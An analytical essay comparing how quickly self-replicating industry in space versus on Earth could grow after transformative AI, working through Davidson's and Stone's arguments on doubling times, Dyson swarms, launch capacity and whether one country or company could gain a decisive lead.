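# Could industry in space outweigh industry on Earth soon after transformative AI?

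## The question, the units and the starting point

Almost all of the world's industry is on Earth. Industry in space consists, for now, of satellites that people build on the ground, launch and replace every few years. Researchers who study the long-run effects of artificial intelligence (AI) ask how long industry would stay mostly on Earth once machines could do the work of building machines. AI-controlled factories could then multiply without needing human workers, first on the ground and perhaps soon afterwards in orbit or on the Moon, and whoever led that growth might gain a great deal of power over everyone else. Researchers disagree over whether growth in space would soon matter more than growth on Earth. Much of the disagreement is about how fast each kind of industry can copy itself, and for how long.

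### Machines that build machines

Transformative AI is AI that can do most of the work humans do, and so changes the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI* (artificial general intelligence), Shulman, a researcher, starts from the human brain, which runs on about 20 watts. Suppose a computer could do skilled work on the same power. Working all 8,760 hours of a year at $100 an hour, a wage that millions of Americans earn, it would do $876,000 worth of work on electricity that costs a fraction of a cent an hour. Today's chips need far more than 20 watts, but the brain shows that this efficiency is possible.

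Cognitive work alone can't build anything physical, so the AI also needs a self-replicating industry. This is a set of mines, factories, robots and power plants that together can build another such set, even if no single robot can copy itself. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a note from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes an array of machines that make parts for other machines and replicate only as a whole. For example, a base might cost $1 billion and produce $1 billion worth of new mines, factories and robots each year. It would double in a year if the new equipment stood idle until the copy was complete, but in 0.69 of a year, a little over eight months, if each machine started work as soon as it was ready, because growth would then compound.

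The doubling time of a quantity such as power capacity or the number of robots is 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by its continuous growth rate, r. World energy demand grew 1.3% in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency's *Demand for all fuels and technologies grew in 2025*, and would double in about 53 years at that rate. Solar generation grew about 30% in the same year, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026). This is equivalent to a continuous rate of 26%, which gives a doubling time of about 2.6 years.

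An industrial explosion is a period of accelerating physical growth that starts when automated factories and robots can build more of themselves without human labour. With fixed technology, the doubling time would stay constant. But industries usually learn to cut their costs as they produce more, and robots that take half the effort to make can double in number twice as often. Forethought guesses, from cost trends in other industries, that the robot population would double between one and five times before its growth rate doubled. Suppose it takes three doublings, and the first three take a year each. The next three then take eighteen months in total, and the three after that take nine months. The robot population grows 512-fold in five and a quarter years, compared with nine years at a steady growth rate.

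Takeoff speed is how quickly AI, and then the physical economy, moves from human-level capability to far beyond it. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that AI research effort grows about 25-fold a year, with computing power for running models growing 2.5-fold and efficiency growing tenfold. At that rate, if AI research effort matched that of all human researchers, it would be 25 times as large a year later. If it doubled every year instead, the same growth would take more than four and a half years. Part of the growth could come from a software intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI software without new chips or factories.

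A developer can run millions of copies of a new AI system as soon as training ends, but even a perfect design for a humanoid robot would need years of production to reach millions of units. Davidson's *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021) uses 30% annual growth in the whole economy as the threshold for explosive growth. At that rate, the world economy would double every two or three years, compared with every 20 to 30 years at the roughly 3% annual growth seen since 1900.

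### What "outweigh" can mean

The claim that space could outweigh Earth can mean any of three things, which could come true at different dates.

In the most literal sense, industry in space outweighs industry on Earth when it uses more power and has more machines. The threshold is the world's total energy use, which will keep rising as industry on Earth grows while industry in space catches up.

A narrower claim is that most new AI chips might go into orbital data centers, which are satellites that run the chips on sunlight and send the results down as data. This would take far less hardware, so it could happen while industry in space was still much smaller than industry on Earth. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) cites forecasts of perhaps 100 gigawatts of new data centers on the ground by 2030. If orbit matched that figure, half of the new computing would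 be in space, but the satellites would use only about 0.5% as much power as the world uses now.

The third claim is that capacity off Earth decides who holds political power on Earth. No fixed number of watts marks the point where this happens. Shulman imagines billions of AI researchers running on chips in orbit and sending designs back down, and they might decide a contest on Earth long before space led in energy. Even a much larger industry might not affect the outcome if its owner could not use it against anyone on Earth, or if a rival on Earth could stop it from growing. The most extreme case is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to allow complete world domination.

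### The scale in watts

Watts are a crude measure of industry, because a steel mill and a chip use power for very different things. But every machine on Earth or in space needs power, and no other unit covers them all.

World energy supply passed 600 exajoules in 2025, according to the Energy Institute. That is an average of about 1.9 × 10¹³ watts, or 19 terawatts, which is around 2,400 watts per person. This figure includes all the heat from burned fuel, much of which does no useful work. Electricity alone averages roughly 3.5 terawatts.

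Sunlight delivers 1.361 kilowatts per square metre at the Earth's distance from the Sun. Over the disc that the Earth presents to the Sun, this comes to about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts, some 9,000 times present human energy use. Clouds and air reflect part of it. Shulman supposes that people could harvest 5 or 10% of the total, which would still provide more than a million watts per person, and he expects waste heat to become the hardest limit at around that level.

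The Sun puts out 3.86 × 10²⁶ watts, according to *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025), Google's study of AI satellites. Earth catches about one part in 2.2 billion of that, and nearly all the rest leaves the solar system. This unused energy is the main physical reason to take industry in space seriously.

### Solar power in orbit today

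SpaceX has not published exact specifications for its Starlink internet satellites, which make up almost two-thirds of the active fleet, so the solar capacity in orbit can only be estimated. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues estimate that the current model, the V2 Mini, has about 105 square metres of panel. With cells that cover 90% of the panel and convert 22% of the sunlight, each satellite would generate 28 kilowatts. Their estimate for the older V1 model is 7 kilowatts.

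We can infer the mix of Starlink models from their average mass. On 26 November 2026, Jonathan's Space Pages' *Satellite statistics* (2026) listed 17,316 active satellites, including 11,177 Starlinks with a combined mass of 6,276 tonnes, or 561 kilograms each on average. The V1 weighs 260 kilograms. The V2 Mini weighed about 800 kilograms at its debut, according to Spaceflight Now's *SpaceX unveils first batch of larger upgraded Starlink satellites*, and a later version weighs 575. V2 Minis would make up 56% of the Starlink fleet if they were all the heavier version and 96% if they were all the lighter one. Starlink's solar panels would then total between 210 and 300 megawatts.

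The other 6,139 active satellites together weigh 5,364 tonnes. If they generate as much power per kilogram as the OneWeb and Iridium communications satellites, they add only 12 to 29 megawatts. The total for all active satellites is then about 300 megawatts, or 3 × 10⁸ watts, when their panels face the Sun. The average is lower because most low orbits pass through the Earth's shadow.

This is very little compared with power generation on Earth. The AI company xAI has reportedly put hundreds of megawatts of gas generation beside its data centers in Memphis alone. According to the IEA, solar generation on the ground rose by 600 terawatt-hours in 2025, or 68 gigawatts averaged over the year. At that pace, ground solar added the equivalent of all the power generation now in orbit about every day and a half.

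| Quantity | Watts | Doublings above present capacity in orbit |
|---|---|---|
| Solar panels in orbit, November 2026 | 3 × 10⁸ | 0 |
| Solar electricity on the ground, 2025 average | 3 × 10¹¹ | 10 |
| World electricity | 3.5 × 10¹² | 13.5 |
| World energy supply | 1.9 × 10¹³ | 16 |
| Sunlight reaching Earth | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | 29 |
| Output of the Sun | 3.86 × 10²⁶ | 60 |

### Counting in doublings

World energy use is about 63,000 times the solar capacity in orbit, so that capacity would have to double about sixteen times to match current world energy use (2^16 = 65,536).

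Doublings are a useful unit here because an industry that copies itself grows in proportion to its own size. A gap of 63,000 to 1 is about sixteen doublings, which would take sixteen years at one doubling a year, or sixteen months at one a month, if the world's energy use stayed constant. Halving the orbital figure to allow for time in shadow adds one doubling, and comparing orbit with the world's electricity instead of all its energy removes two and a half. Both corrections matter far less than whether a doubling takes a month or a decade.

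Growth of this kind also looks negligible until late. Four doublings before industry in space matched today's world energy use, it would be using only a sixteenth as much.

Nothing in orbit copies itself yet. Every satellite comes from factories on the ground, so the early doublings depend on how much those factories can build and rockets can lift. Launching 100 gigawatts of data centers would cover more than eight of the sixteen doublings without any factories in space. Self-replication off Earth matters for the later doublings, which would begin to strain Earth's capacity to build and launch the cargo.

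Industry in space can catch up with industry on the ground only by growing faster. The ground leads by 63,000 to 1 today. If both double every year, then after ten years each is 1,024 times larger and the ground still leads by 63,000 to 1, while the difference in watts has grown about a thousandfold. More generally, if space doubles in time a and the ground in time b, then after time t the ratio of space to ground is its starting value multiplied by 2^(t/a − t/b). When a equals b, the exponent is zero and the ratio stays constant. This remains true if both doubling times shrink from years to weeks, as long as they stay equal.

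Industry in space can therefore catch up with industry on Earth only by doubling more often, or by continuing to double after industry on Earth has stopped growing. Space also has far more room for growth. Energy use could double about 13 times from its present level before it equaled all the sunlight that reaches Earth, but heat would probably stop growth on Earth three or four doublings earlier. It could double 44 times before it equaled the Sun's total output.

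### Four views

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* leans towards the view that industry on Earth decides which country becomes dominant, and that space matters later. A dominant country could use resources in space to lock in its position, but those resources would not make it dominant in the first place unless the race for them is winner-takes-all. *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that an early start in space can overcome a lead on Earth. An actor far behind on Earth could pass the leader by being first to build a Dyson swarm, a very large number of separate solar collectors orbiting the Sun. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX now owns both the rockets and an AI laboratory, expects AI computing to move to orbit within years because he thinks space will soon be the cheapest place to run it. Sceptics,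 whose objections Rob Wiblin puts to Shulman in an interview, think that industry will not grow that fast either on Earth or in space. They argue that computers have so far done little to speed up economic growth, and that shortages, regulation and public alarm would slow the factories down.

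## The view that industry on Earth decides and space comes after

In a Forethought essay on whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world, Tom Davidson looks for a way to gain a decisive strategic advantage without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm. The leading country would keep growing faster than everyone else until it produced nearly all of the world's output. Davidson's conclusions are tentative, and he sets aside the question of whether rivals would use force to stop the leader. His argument about growth on Earth explains how a country could get far ahead, while his argument about unclaimed resources, most of them in space, mainly explains how it could stay there.

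### Why the larger economy pulls away

Two economies that double equally often keep the same relative size. Davidson's superexponential growth argument is that after transformative AI, the larger economy would grow faster. AI and robots would let a country turn its output directly into more labour, which it can't do today. The extra labour would produce more output, which could be turned into still more labour, so growth would speed up as the economy got bigger.

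He illustrates this with a hyperbolic equation:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Here Y₀ is initial output, t is time in years and k is a constant. The growth rate is k times current output, so an economy twice as large has twice the growth rate.

Suppose world output is 100, one country produces 60 of it, and everyone else forms a single economy that produces 40. The two neither trade nor copy each other. If k is 0.0005, the leader starts out growing at 3% a year and the others at 2%.

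| Year | Leader's output | Everyone else's output | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 20 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 30 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 33 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

Four months later the equation gives the leader infinite output, while everyone else has reached 120. A real economy would run out of energy, materials or new ideas first, so the equation is only a guide to the years before that. If growth rates started ten times as high, the whole sequence would take a little over three years.

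Davidson also explains the effect as a lead in time. At 3% growth, a country whose economy is 50% larger than its rival's is about 14 years ahead on the same path, and it stays 14 years ahead. Once output doubles every two years, a 14-year lead is seven doublings, so the leader's economy is 128 times as large as its rival's. In general, a lead of L years makes the leader's economy 2^(L/d) times as large, where d is the doubling time in years. A six-month lead makes an economy only 41% larger than its rival if output doubles every year, but 64 times as large if it doubles every month. The argument therefore depends on growth eventually becoming very fast. Davidson thinks output would have to double at least every couple of years, and that doublings in weeks are plausible at the limits of technology.

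He acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth this much. Clancy (2026), in *Is the Industrial Revolution a good precedent for explosive economic growth today?*, argues that the Industrial Revolution is a misleading precedent. British output per person grew by about 0.07% a year between 1252 and 1652 and by about 1.02% a year between 1850 and 1913, a fifteenfold acceleration that people who expect explosive growth often cite. But single years of growth at ten times the long-run average were fairly common when the Industrial Revolution began, and they are much rarer now. An acceleration of similar size relative to normal year-to-year variation would raise growth in the richest economies today to only about 2.8% a year. This weakens the analogy more than it weakens Davidson's mechanism, since nineteenth-century machines still needed human operators and AI-controlled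 ones might not.

### Why the leader needs more than half

Davidson first considers the objection that countries trade, and countries that trade freely grow more like one economy. If each country's growth depends on their combined output, they all grow at the same rate and their shares of that output stay the same.

The United States produces about 25% of world output. If it stopped trading while other countries kept trading with one another, it would be the smaller of two economies and its share would shrink towards zero. It couldn't credibly threaten to stop trading, so Davidson doubts that it could raise its share to half by bargaining.

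By contrast, a country with more than half of world output could stop trading and still outgrow everyone else. It might never have to, because the threat alone would let it insist on terms that preserved its lead.

Davidson thinks a country could plausibly reach that threshold. Britain's share of world output rose from 1% to 8% between 1500 and 1900. Growing eightfold relative to everyone else would raise the United States' share to about 70%, or China's to two-thirds. Britain took four centuries and started from a tiny share, so this is a loose guide at best. A group of allies might also qualify. By Davidson's rounded figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together produce 50.5% of world output, though they would fall below half without Canada.

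### Why copying is the hardest problem

No country can make everything it needs. Chip production, for example, depends on specialised firms in many countries, including the Dutch company ASML, whose machines print the most advanced chips. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade cuts every country's output to a third. A country that had more than half of world output would still have more than half, and it would need about 1.6 doublings to recover. That would take nineteen months if output doubles every year, or about seven weeks if it doubles every month.

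The assumption of equal damage matters a great deal. If the leader fell from 60 to 20 while everyone else fell only from 40 to 30, the leader would lose its majority. Davidson doesn't find this objection convincing, because he thinks that a gradual separation is more likely than a sudden one and that a country might well accept slower growth for a while in return for lasting dominance.

Davidson takes the diffusion of technology much more seriously. Countries behind the leader can copy technologies that the leader had to discover. This is partly why Japan and China grew faster than the United States for long periods of the twentieth century. When OpenAI announced its o1 model, it published a graph showing that performance rose as the model used more computing power to answer. Davidson thinks the graph alone made such systems much easier to reproduce. Rivals can also train their own models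 on the outputs of any AI they can buy access to, and take apart robots and chips to learn how they work.

Trade and self-sufficiency only make it harder for a leader to outgrow the world. Diffusion could prevent it altogether, because followers who copy quickly enough grow as fast as the leader, whatever their size. Diffusion also happens by default. AI companies in the United States would have plenty of cognitive labour to sell, but most of the world's factories, raw materials and manual workers are in other countries, and competing companies would rush to combine the two. Davidson's example is an American AI that tells German workers how to build robots with the machines they already have. The first self-replicating robots would then be spread across many countries, and each generation would build the next in the same place.

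To stop this, the American government would have to ban sales that made both the seller and the country richer. Each sale helps the firm that makes it, but the whole country loses some of its share of future output. Davidson can imagine two groups trying this. One is an alliance that extends today's export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. The other is a small group that seizes power and runs the state with obedient AI.

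Copying takes time, however, and the same delay leaves followers further behind when growth is faster. If a rival needs a year to reproduce a technology and the leader's output doubles every month, the leader's output grows 4,096-fold that year. Diffusion can keep the gap small only if copying speeds up too, which probably requires the followers to have AI nearly as good as the leader's. Davidson expects AI companies to sell followers such AI unless a government intervenes. He says he is most uncertain about this part of the essay.

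His last objection is that people might refuse to start for fear of setting a precedent. If 51 of 100 equal producers can band together and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson doubts that this prospect would stop them, because a shared ideology might hold allies together, and a government could prevent part of its own country from breaking away.

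He tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop others from copying it.

### Keeping a lead by taking space

Davidson's second argument, which he calls grabbing new resources, is about things that nobody owns yet. He mentions the high seas and patents, but sunlight in space is by far the largest of these resources. A country could use a temporary lead in technology, wealth or arms to take most of the solar system's energy.

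A country's lead on Earth would limit how much of space it could take. Expansion into space requires rockets, robots and factories, and a country with 60% of world output would have roughly 60% of them. The other countries would have good reason to use their 40% to expand too, especially if they expected whoever got ahead in space to dominate them. The leader would then end up with about 60% of space, the same as its share of output. It might get more if it could convince the others that it would respect their sovereignty, since they would have less reason to resist.

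Even dividing space in proportion to economic output could make a temporary lead permanent. Suppose better technology has given the United States 90% of world output. Once it reaches the limits of technology and stops growing, other countries can catch up. But if it claims 90% of the solar system while it is still ahead, the others will have only a tenth of the energy even after they match its technology, and controlling all the sunlight that reaches Earth would add little to their share.

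Space could create a lead only if the race for it were winner-takes-all, so that a country with 60% of output could take more than 90% of the resources. Davidson finds this plausible but leaves it open. Stone, Parrack and Moorhouse (2026), in *Could a first mover lock everyone out of outer space?*, estimate that a country that occupied the best orbits and lunar sites first would raise a rival's costs by only 5 to 7%, or $49 billion to $73 billion on a project of about $1 trillion. They give a 5% chance that shutting rivals out by force would lead to a decisive strategic advantage.

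That supports Davidson's doubts about a winner-takes-all race, but the rest of the forecast by Stone and colleagues doesn't fit well with his proportional division. They give only a 10% chance that the balance of power in space would mainly reflect the existing one on Earth. They put the remaining 85% on the first mover gaining a large lead that a well-resourced follower could still overcome. These odds are their own judgment.

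Launch capacity is one reason countries' shares of space might differ from their shares of world output. In Forethought's podcast episode *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance (with Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson)* (2026), the two researchers discuss why SpaceX could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying. The United States would then start with nearly all launch capacity but only a quarter of world output. Rivals could build their own rockets, but their combined capacity would have to double between six and seven times to match American capacity, even if the latter stayed the same.

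### Room for growth on Earth

In a comment on the *3 stages* post about early starts in space, Davidson guessed that the race might be over before space mattered. He wrote that output on Earth can still grow by so many orders of magnitude that superexponential growth could produce a decisive strategic advantage without anyone leaving the planet. He added that he might be wrong.

The hyperbolic equation gives a rough way to check this. Energy use on Earth could perhaps double nine or ten times, growing 500- to 1,000-fold, before heat stopped it. If output grew in step with energy, a country that started with 60% of world output would reach 90% after fewer than four doublings of the total, and one that started with 51% would get there after nearly seven. Growth on Earth alone could therefore turn even a narrow majority into an overwhelming one, as long as other countries can't copy the leader.

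A smaller lead might be enough. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast conversation between Davidson and his colleague Will MacAskill, discusses the idea that an economy twice the size of its rival's could be 30 years ahead in technology, enough for military dominance. Economies have doubled about every 30 years in recent history, so if both followed the same path, the larger one would be about 30 years further along. This reasoning holds only if the larger economy is larger because of its technology. India's economy, for example, is several times the size of Norway's but is not decades ahead in technology.

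Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who comments on the forum as kokotajlod, made a related point under the same post. He argues that anyone who can build self-replicating industry in space can presumably build it on Earth too, so everyone with the technology would already be racing to expand on Earth. He agrees that Dyson swarms matter a great deal and that a one-year head start would be decisive, but he expects no country with the technology to give its rivals that head start. At such growth rates, he says, waiting a year would be like the United States choosing not to grow its economy for a century.

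It is also easier to start on Earth, where factories have air, water, roads and suppliers nearby. A factory on the Moon has to import whatever it can't make. Kokotajlo's argument is weaker for a country that has the technology but can't use it freely at home, for example because its laws or voters won't allow enough new factories and power plants.

### How a small base could overtake a large one

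Davidson also asks whether a single company could outgrow the world. He puts the world's productive capital (factories, machines, buildings and so on) at about $400 trillion, or four times annual output. Nobody could buy that much, even by spending $1 trillion a year. But if a company with a monopoly on the best AI acquired $1 trillion of capital, then doubled it every month for the nine months before a competitor caught up, it would end up with $512 trillion, more than the world's capital today.

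The margin is small, and the example assumes that everyone else's capital doesn't grow. If it doubled once a year, it would reach about $670 trillion in those nine months and the company would fall short. But the company's own growth might accelerate. If its doubling time halved after every three doublings, it could fit nine doublings into nine months even if the first one took 52 days.

Davidson would bet against doublings this fast immediately after AI reaches human level. He expects capital to double in about a year at that point, which would turn the company's $1 trillion into only $1.7 trillion by the deadline. He later added a note that he had started counting too early, since the company would have its greatest advantage just after a software intelligence explosion, when its AI would be far better than human researchers. He now finds fast enough doublings more plausible. He still thinks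 the outcome is unlikely, because the company would need the cooperation or inaction of a government that could see the company's industrial capacity turning into military power.

The same arithmetic applies to a base in space. The company has to close a gap of 400 to 1, or between eight and nine doublings, while solar capacity in orbit is about sixteen doublings below world energy use. The company could also buy parts and materials from existing suppliers on Earth as it grows, whereas a base in space would have to make most of its own equipment or keep paying for launches.

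### What would make the view fail

Davidson's view depends on one country getting far ahead before growth on Earth stops. If copying kept the largest economies about the same size until then, space would be the next place where any of them could pull ahead. An early stop would also limit any lead. If laws or public opposition halted growth after three doublings, a country that began with 51% of world output would end with only 58%, even with no copying.

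The view would also fail if a country with a minority of world output could take most of space. A near-monopoly on launch might allow that, if the country used it to build self-replicating industry in space before its rivals built their own rockets.

Finally, industry in space might grow much faster than industry on Earth. Suppose industry on Earth doubles every year for ten years and then stops growing, while industry in space doubles every six months. Industry in space needs 26 doublings to catch up, 16 to close the present gap and 10 to match Earth's growth, so it catches up after 13 years, three years after growth on Earth stops. To overtake while industry on Earth was still growing, it would have to double more than 2.6 times as often. Even if rockets from Earth supplied the first eight doublings, industry in space would need 18 more in the time industry on Earth took for ten.

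## The view that an early start in space overtakes Earth

Davidson asks how one country could pull away from the others on Earth. Jordan Stone, a visiting scholar at Forethought who previously researched astrobiology as a PhD student at Imperial College London, considers what happens if no country does. His *3 stages* post, published in November 2025, describes three contests that could settle who controls the long-term future. The first is for the Earth, and someone might win it with the most powerful AI or by mastering self-replicating machines. If nobody does, the next is for the Sun's energy, which would go to whoever controls a Dyson swarm. The last is for the galaxy.

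Stone gives odds of about 70% that the first contest decides the outcome and about 30% that the second does, which leaves almost no chance for the third. So even he expects the outcome to be decided on Earth more often than not. His claim is about the other cases, where several powers with advanced AI and self-replicating machines still face one another.

Stone gives the galaxy so little weight because the owner of even a partial swarm could stop rivals from leaving. Suppose one actor sends a probe to Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system, while another starts a swarm. The probe would be unlikely to arrive in much less than a century, and if lasers pushed it, the swarm's owner could block the beam. He suspects this is a minority view, since he reads Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* as giving more weight to races to other stars.

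Stone thinks construction of a swarm could start between 2035 and 2060, depending mainly on when transformative AI arrives. Elsewhere in the post he says 5 to 20 years, which would mean 2030 to 2045. He expects a full swarm to take between 20 and 60 years. When Kokotajlo asked where that range came from, Stone called it a subjective opinion that he had reached by modifying a published model. He didn't want to share his version, partly because it was unfinished and partly because it might be dangerous to show that swarms are easier to build than people think.

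### Taking Mercury apart

The published model comes from *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013), a paper about why humanity sees no sign of aliens. The title refers to how long the Sun would take to supply the energy to launch probes to every reachable galaxy. Launching them requires a Dyson swarm for power, so the paper includes a short calculation of how quickly robots could build one out of Mercury. It assumes that machines can do any task people can, and its estimates reflect what known physics allows rather than what anyone is likely to build.

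The calculation starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. Sunlight there delivers about 9 kilowatts per square metre, so the panels receive 9 gigawatts, a third of which becomes useful power. A tenth of this useful power, 300 megawatts, is used to throw material into space, and the rest is used to process the material or is lost. Lifting a kilogram off Mercury takes about 9 megajoules, so 300 megawatts can lift 33 kilograms a second, or roughly a million tonnes a year. Half of this material is suitable for new collectors, which weigh 3.92 kilograms per square metre. One square kilometre of collector therefore supplies the material for about 134 more each year, or one in less than three days.

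What slows the process down is an assumed delay of five years between lifting the material and having a working collector in orbit. The growth in collector area, A, depends on how much area was already working when the material left the planet:

dA/dt = g × A(t − τ)

After a few cycles the swarm grows exponentially at a steady rate r, where r = g × e^(−rτ), g is 134 a year and τ is the delay. With a delay of five years, r is 0.98 a year and the swarm doubles every eight and a half months.

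Armstrong and Sandberg find that Mercury would be completely dismantled in 31 years and 85 days, with most of the mass removed in the last four years. The simplified equation gives about 36 years, which is close enough to use it to test the effect of changing the delay.

| Delay | Steady doubling time | Time to match present world energy use | Time to reach 1,000 times that | Time to use up Mercury |
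|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 8.5 months | 11 years | 17 years | 36 years |
| 1 year | 10 weeks | 2.8 years | 4.8 years | 10 years |
| 1 month | 12 days | 5 months | 9 months | 21 months |

The next-to-last column matters most for whether space overtakes Earth, because heat would probably stop growth on the ground at about 1,000 times present energy use. In this model the swarm passes that level at less than a billionth of its final size, so a tiny part of a Dyson swarm would be enough to give its owner more energy than everyone on Earth.

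The last column is hard to believe, even with a five-year delay. Lifting the whole of Mercury takes 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules. If most of that work happened in four years and only 1% of the energy turned into heat at the surface, the ground would have to reach about 2,400 kelvin to radiate it away, well above iron's melting point of 1,811 kelvin. The early stages don't have this problem, because even 1,000 times present world energy use, spread over Mercury's surface, is about 250 watts per square metre, much less than the sunlight that already falls there.

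A bigger weakness in the early stages is that the model counts the energy needed for processing but leaves out the machines that do it. The base must handle 2,900 tonnes of rock on its first day, and it never imports anything. The doubling time would rise only from eight and a half months to nine and a half if the factories weighed as much as the collectors they served, but to 2.3 years if they weighed a hundred times as much. The model also assumes that robots could build such factories on another world.

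The starting square kilometre is also large by today's standards. It would generate 3 gigawatts, ten times the power of all the solar panels now in orbit, and at 3.92 kilograms per square metre the collectors alone would weigh 3,900 tonnes, a third as much as all active satellites combined. But starting with a thousandth of the area would add only ten doublings, or about seven years with the five-year delay and four months with the one-month delay. This is the best support for Stone's claim that a modest investment could set off a swarm.

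### Checking the post's figures

Stone describes the five-year construction time as essentially the doubling time, which makes the model look far slower than it is. Growing from one square kilometre to a full swarm requires about 55 doublings, which would take more than 270 years at five years each.

His own figures imply much faster growth. He says a first mover's collectors would cover 80 times their original area after four years, which means doubling every 7.6 months, close to the eight and a half months above. At that rate they would cover about 240 times the original area after five years, but he gives 150 times, so growth must be slowing by then, and he doesn't explain why.

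Kokotajlo thinks even this is too slow. A colony of a billion kilograms would have to grow by a factor of 10¹⁴ to reach the mass of Mercury, which takes about four years at one doubling a month. His estimate leaves out the problem of heat, which he suggests builders could avoid by mining many cold asteroids instead. Stone largely agrees about speed. He imagines that robots designed by advanced AI might turn asteroid material into collectors in days or weeks, unless they ran short of something rare, such as materials for onboard computers or argon for thrusters. But at that speed, a full swarm would take far less than 20 years, so his published range makes sense only if shortages, heat or the time needed to build the first factories slow the work down.

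He also writes that 0.1% of a Dyson swarm would generate 700 million times more energy than Earth. A thousandth of the Sun's output is 3.9 × 10²³ watts, which is about 20 billion times world energy use and 2.3 million times the sunlight that reaches Earth, so neither comparison gives a figure close to 700 million. A complete swarm that converted a third of its sunlight would generate roughly 700 million times the sunlight that reaches Earth, so he may have forgotten to divide by 1,000. The mistake doesn't affect his argument, since any of these ratios would be overwhelming.

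His claim that 0.1% of a swarm is at least 80% of the way to a full one is better supported. Growing from 0.1% to a full swarm requires ten doublings, or about seven of the 36 years he takes from the paper.

Stone prefers asteroids to Mercury and says they contain more than enough material. Whether they do depends on how thin the collectors are. He describes them as about a millimetre thick. Even at half that thickness, as in Armstrong and Sandberg's design, a full swarm at Mercury's distance from the Sun would need 1.7 × 10²³ kilograms of iron. The main asteroid belt has a mass of about 2.4 × 10²¹ kilograms, a seventieth of that. It could easily supply a thousandth of the swarm, or a complete one made of much thinner film.

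### How a weaker actor could win

Stone's most distinctive claim is that a country or company far behind on Earth could still win by starting first in space. This follows from exponential growth if everyone's collectors multiply at the same rate. A one-year head start makes a swarm 2.7 times as large as a rival swarm that began with the same area with the five-year delay, and 37 times as large with a one-year delay.

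If the early starter has the same one-year lead but only a tenth of its rival's initial area, it ends up with about 21% of the combined swarm with the five-year delay and 79% with the one-year delay. The builders' initial resources matter less when swarms grow faster.

The result would then be hard to reverse, because once collectors surround the Sun, any built further out would be in their shade. Stone points out that a rival could still build closer in and shade the first swarm, which might start a race inwards until the collectors overheated or melted. He takes this as a sign that one actor would end up in control. But such a race would favour the best design, which might not be the first.

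Stone suggests several reasons the leading powers might let a weaker one get ahead. The weaker power might already have mines and factories in space, or it might spend so much that others would refuse to match it. Its rivals might be too busy competing for survival on Earth to spare the resources. Or it might build slowly and secretly until the swarm was too large to catch.

The post illustrates this with a story. Transformative AI arrives in 2030 and leads to bases on the Moon and then an asteroid mining industry, which one or two companies come to dominate. One of them starts making solar panels from what it mines and uses their power to mine more. Its existing equipment and asteroid claims give it about a five-year lead over everyone else. Stone thinks the company never has to break the law, although many people argue that the Outer Space Treaty forbids mining for profit.

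Stone calculates that if the first mover had spent $500 million, a rival who began four years later would need to spend 80 times as much, or $40 billion, to catch up, and might not be able to build and launch that many collectors at any price.

### Would rivals let it happen?

The United States or China could afford $40 billion, and Stone's calculation assumes that the rival's economy does not grow. If its output doubled every year, it would be 16 times as large after four years, and $40 billion would be only five times the share of its output that $500 million was at the start. Launch capacity would be the harder problem, since a rival would have to launch 80 times as much equipment or build it from a smaller base in space.

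This is also why a country might sensibly expand on Earth first. Starting with 1,000 square kilometres of collectors instead of one requires about ten more doublings on Earth, which take ten years at one doubling a year or five years at two. A swarm with the five-year delay grows 1,000-fold in about seven years. Going to space early is therefore faster than growing on Earth at one doubling a year but slower than growing at two, at least until growth on Earth stops.

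RAND, an American research institute, similarly argues that the advantage of making a military move in space first has to be measured against what the first mover could have expected if it had waited, and that this depends on what its adversaries do. Stone mostly compares the first mover with the second, which shows how large a lead could become but not whether others would let the first mover keep it.

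Kokotajlo answered that rivals with the same technology would never allow the head start. Stone replied that the weaker actor would be investing in space while the others invested on the ground, rather than waiting for them to fall behind. This could happen, but only while the leaders underestimate swarms. A government advised by very capable AI would understand the effects of repeated doubling as well as Stone does, and a rival's first successful factory in space would give it strong reason to start its own.

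Another commenter on the post objected that most of the necessary technology doesn't exist. The commenter said that people who write papers about mining in space or beaming power to the ground are as far from a self-replicating factory as a medieval blacksmith was from a modern battery plant. A research programme larger than Apollo might close the gap, but it would be impossible to hide. Transformative AI weakens the objection about missing technology, because it could do in a few years the research that would take people many decades. It weakens the point about secrecy much less, since somebody would still have to test and launch the machines.

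Stone is only about 20% confident that anyone could hide a swarm, and he doesn't think it would stay hidden for long. He suggests that a company could pass it off as a mining operation, build on the far side of the Sun, or keep the thin collectors edge-on to Earth. But a working collector has to face the Sun, and from the middle of the asteroid belt the Sun and Earth are never more than about 22 degrees apart in the sky, so a collector there would nearly face Earth too. Collectors nearer the Sun could be edge-on to Earth, but only for short parts of each orbit. Building on the far side of the Sun would hide the swarm better from telescopes on Earth, but not from a spacecraft elsewhere in the solar system.

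Secrecy matters less if a lead is enough by itself to stay ahead, but Stone's later work suggests that it might not be. The 2026 forecast he wrote with Parrack and Moorhouse puts most of its probability on the first mover having a large lead that a well-resourced follower could still overcome. This is hard to reconcile with the post's scenario, in which nobody can catch up after five years.

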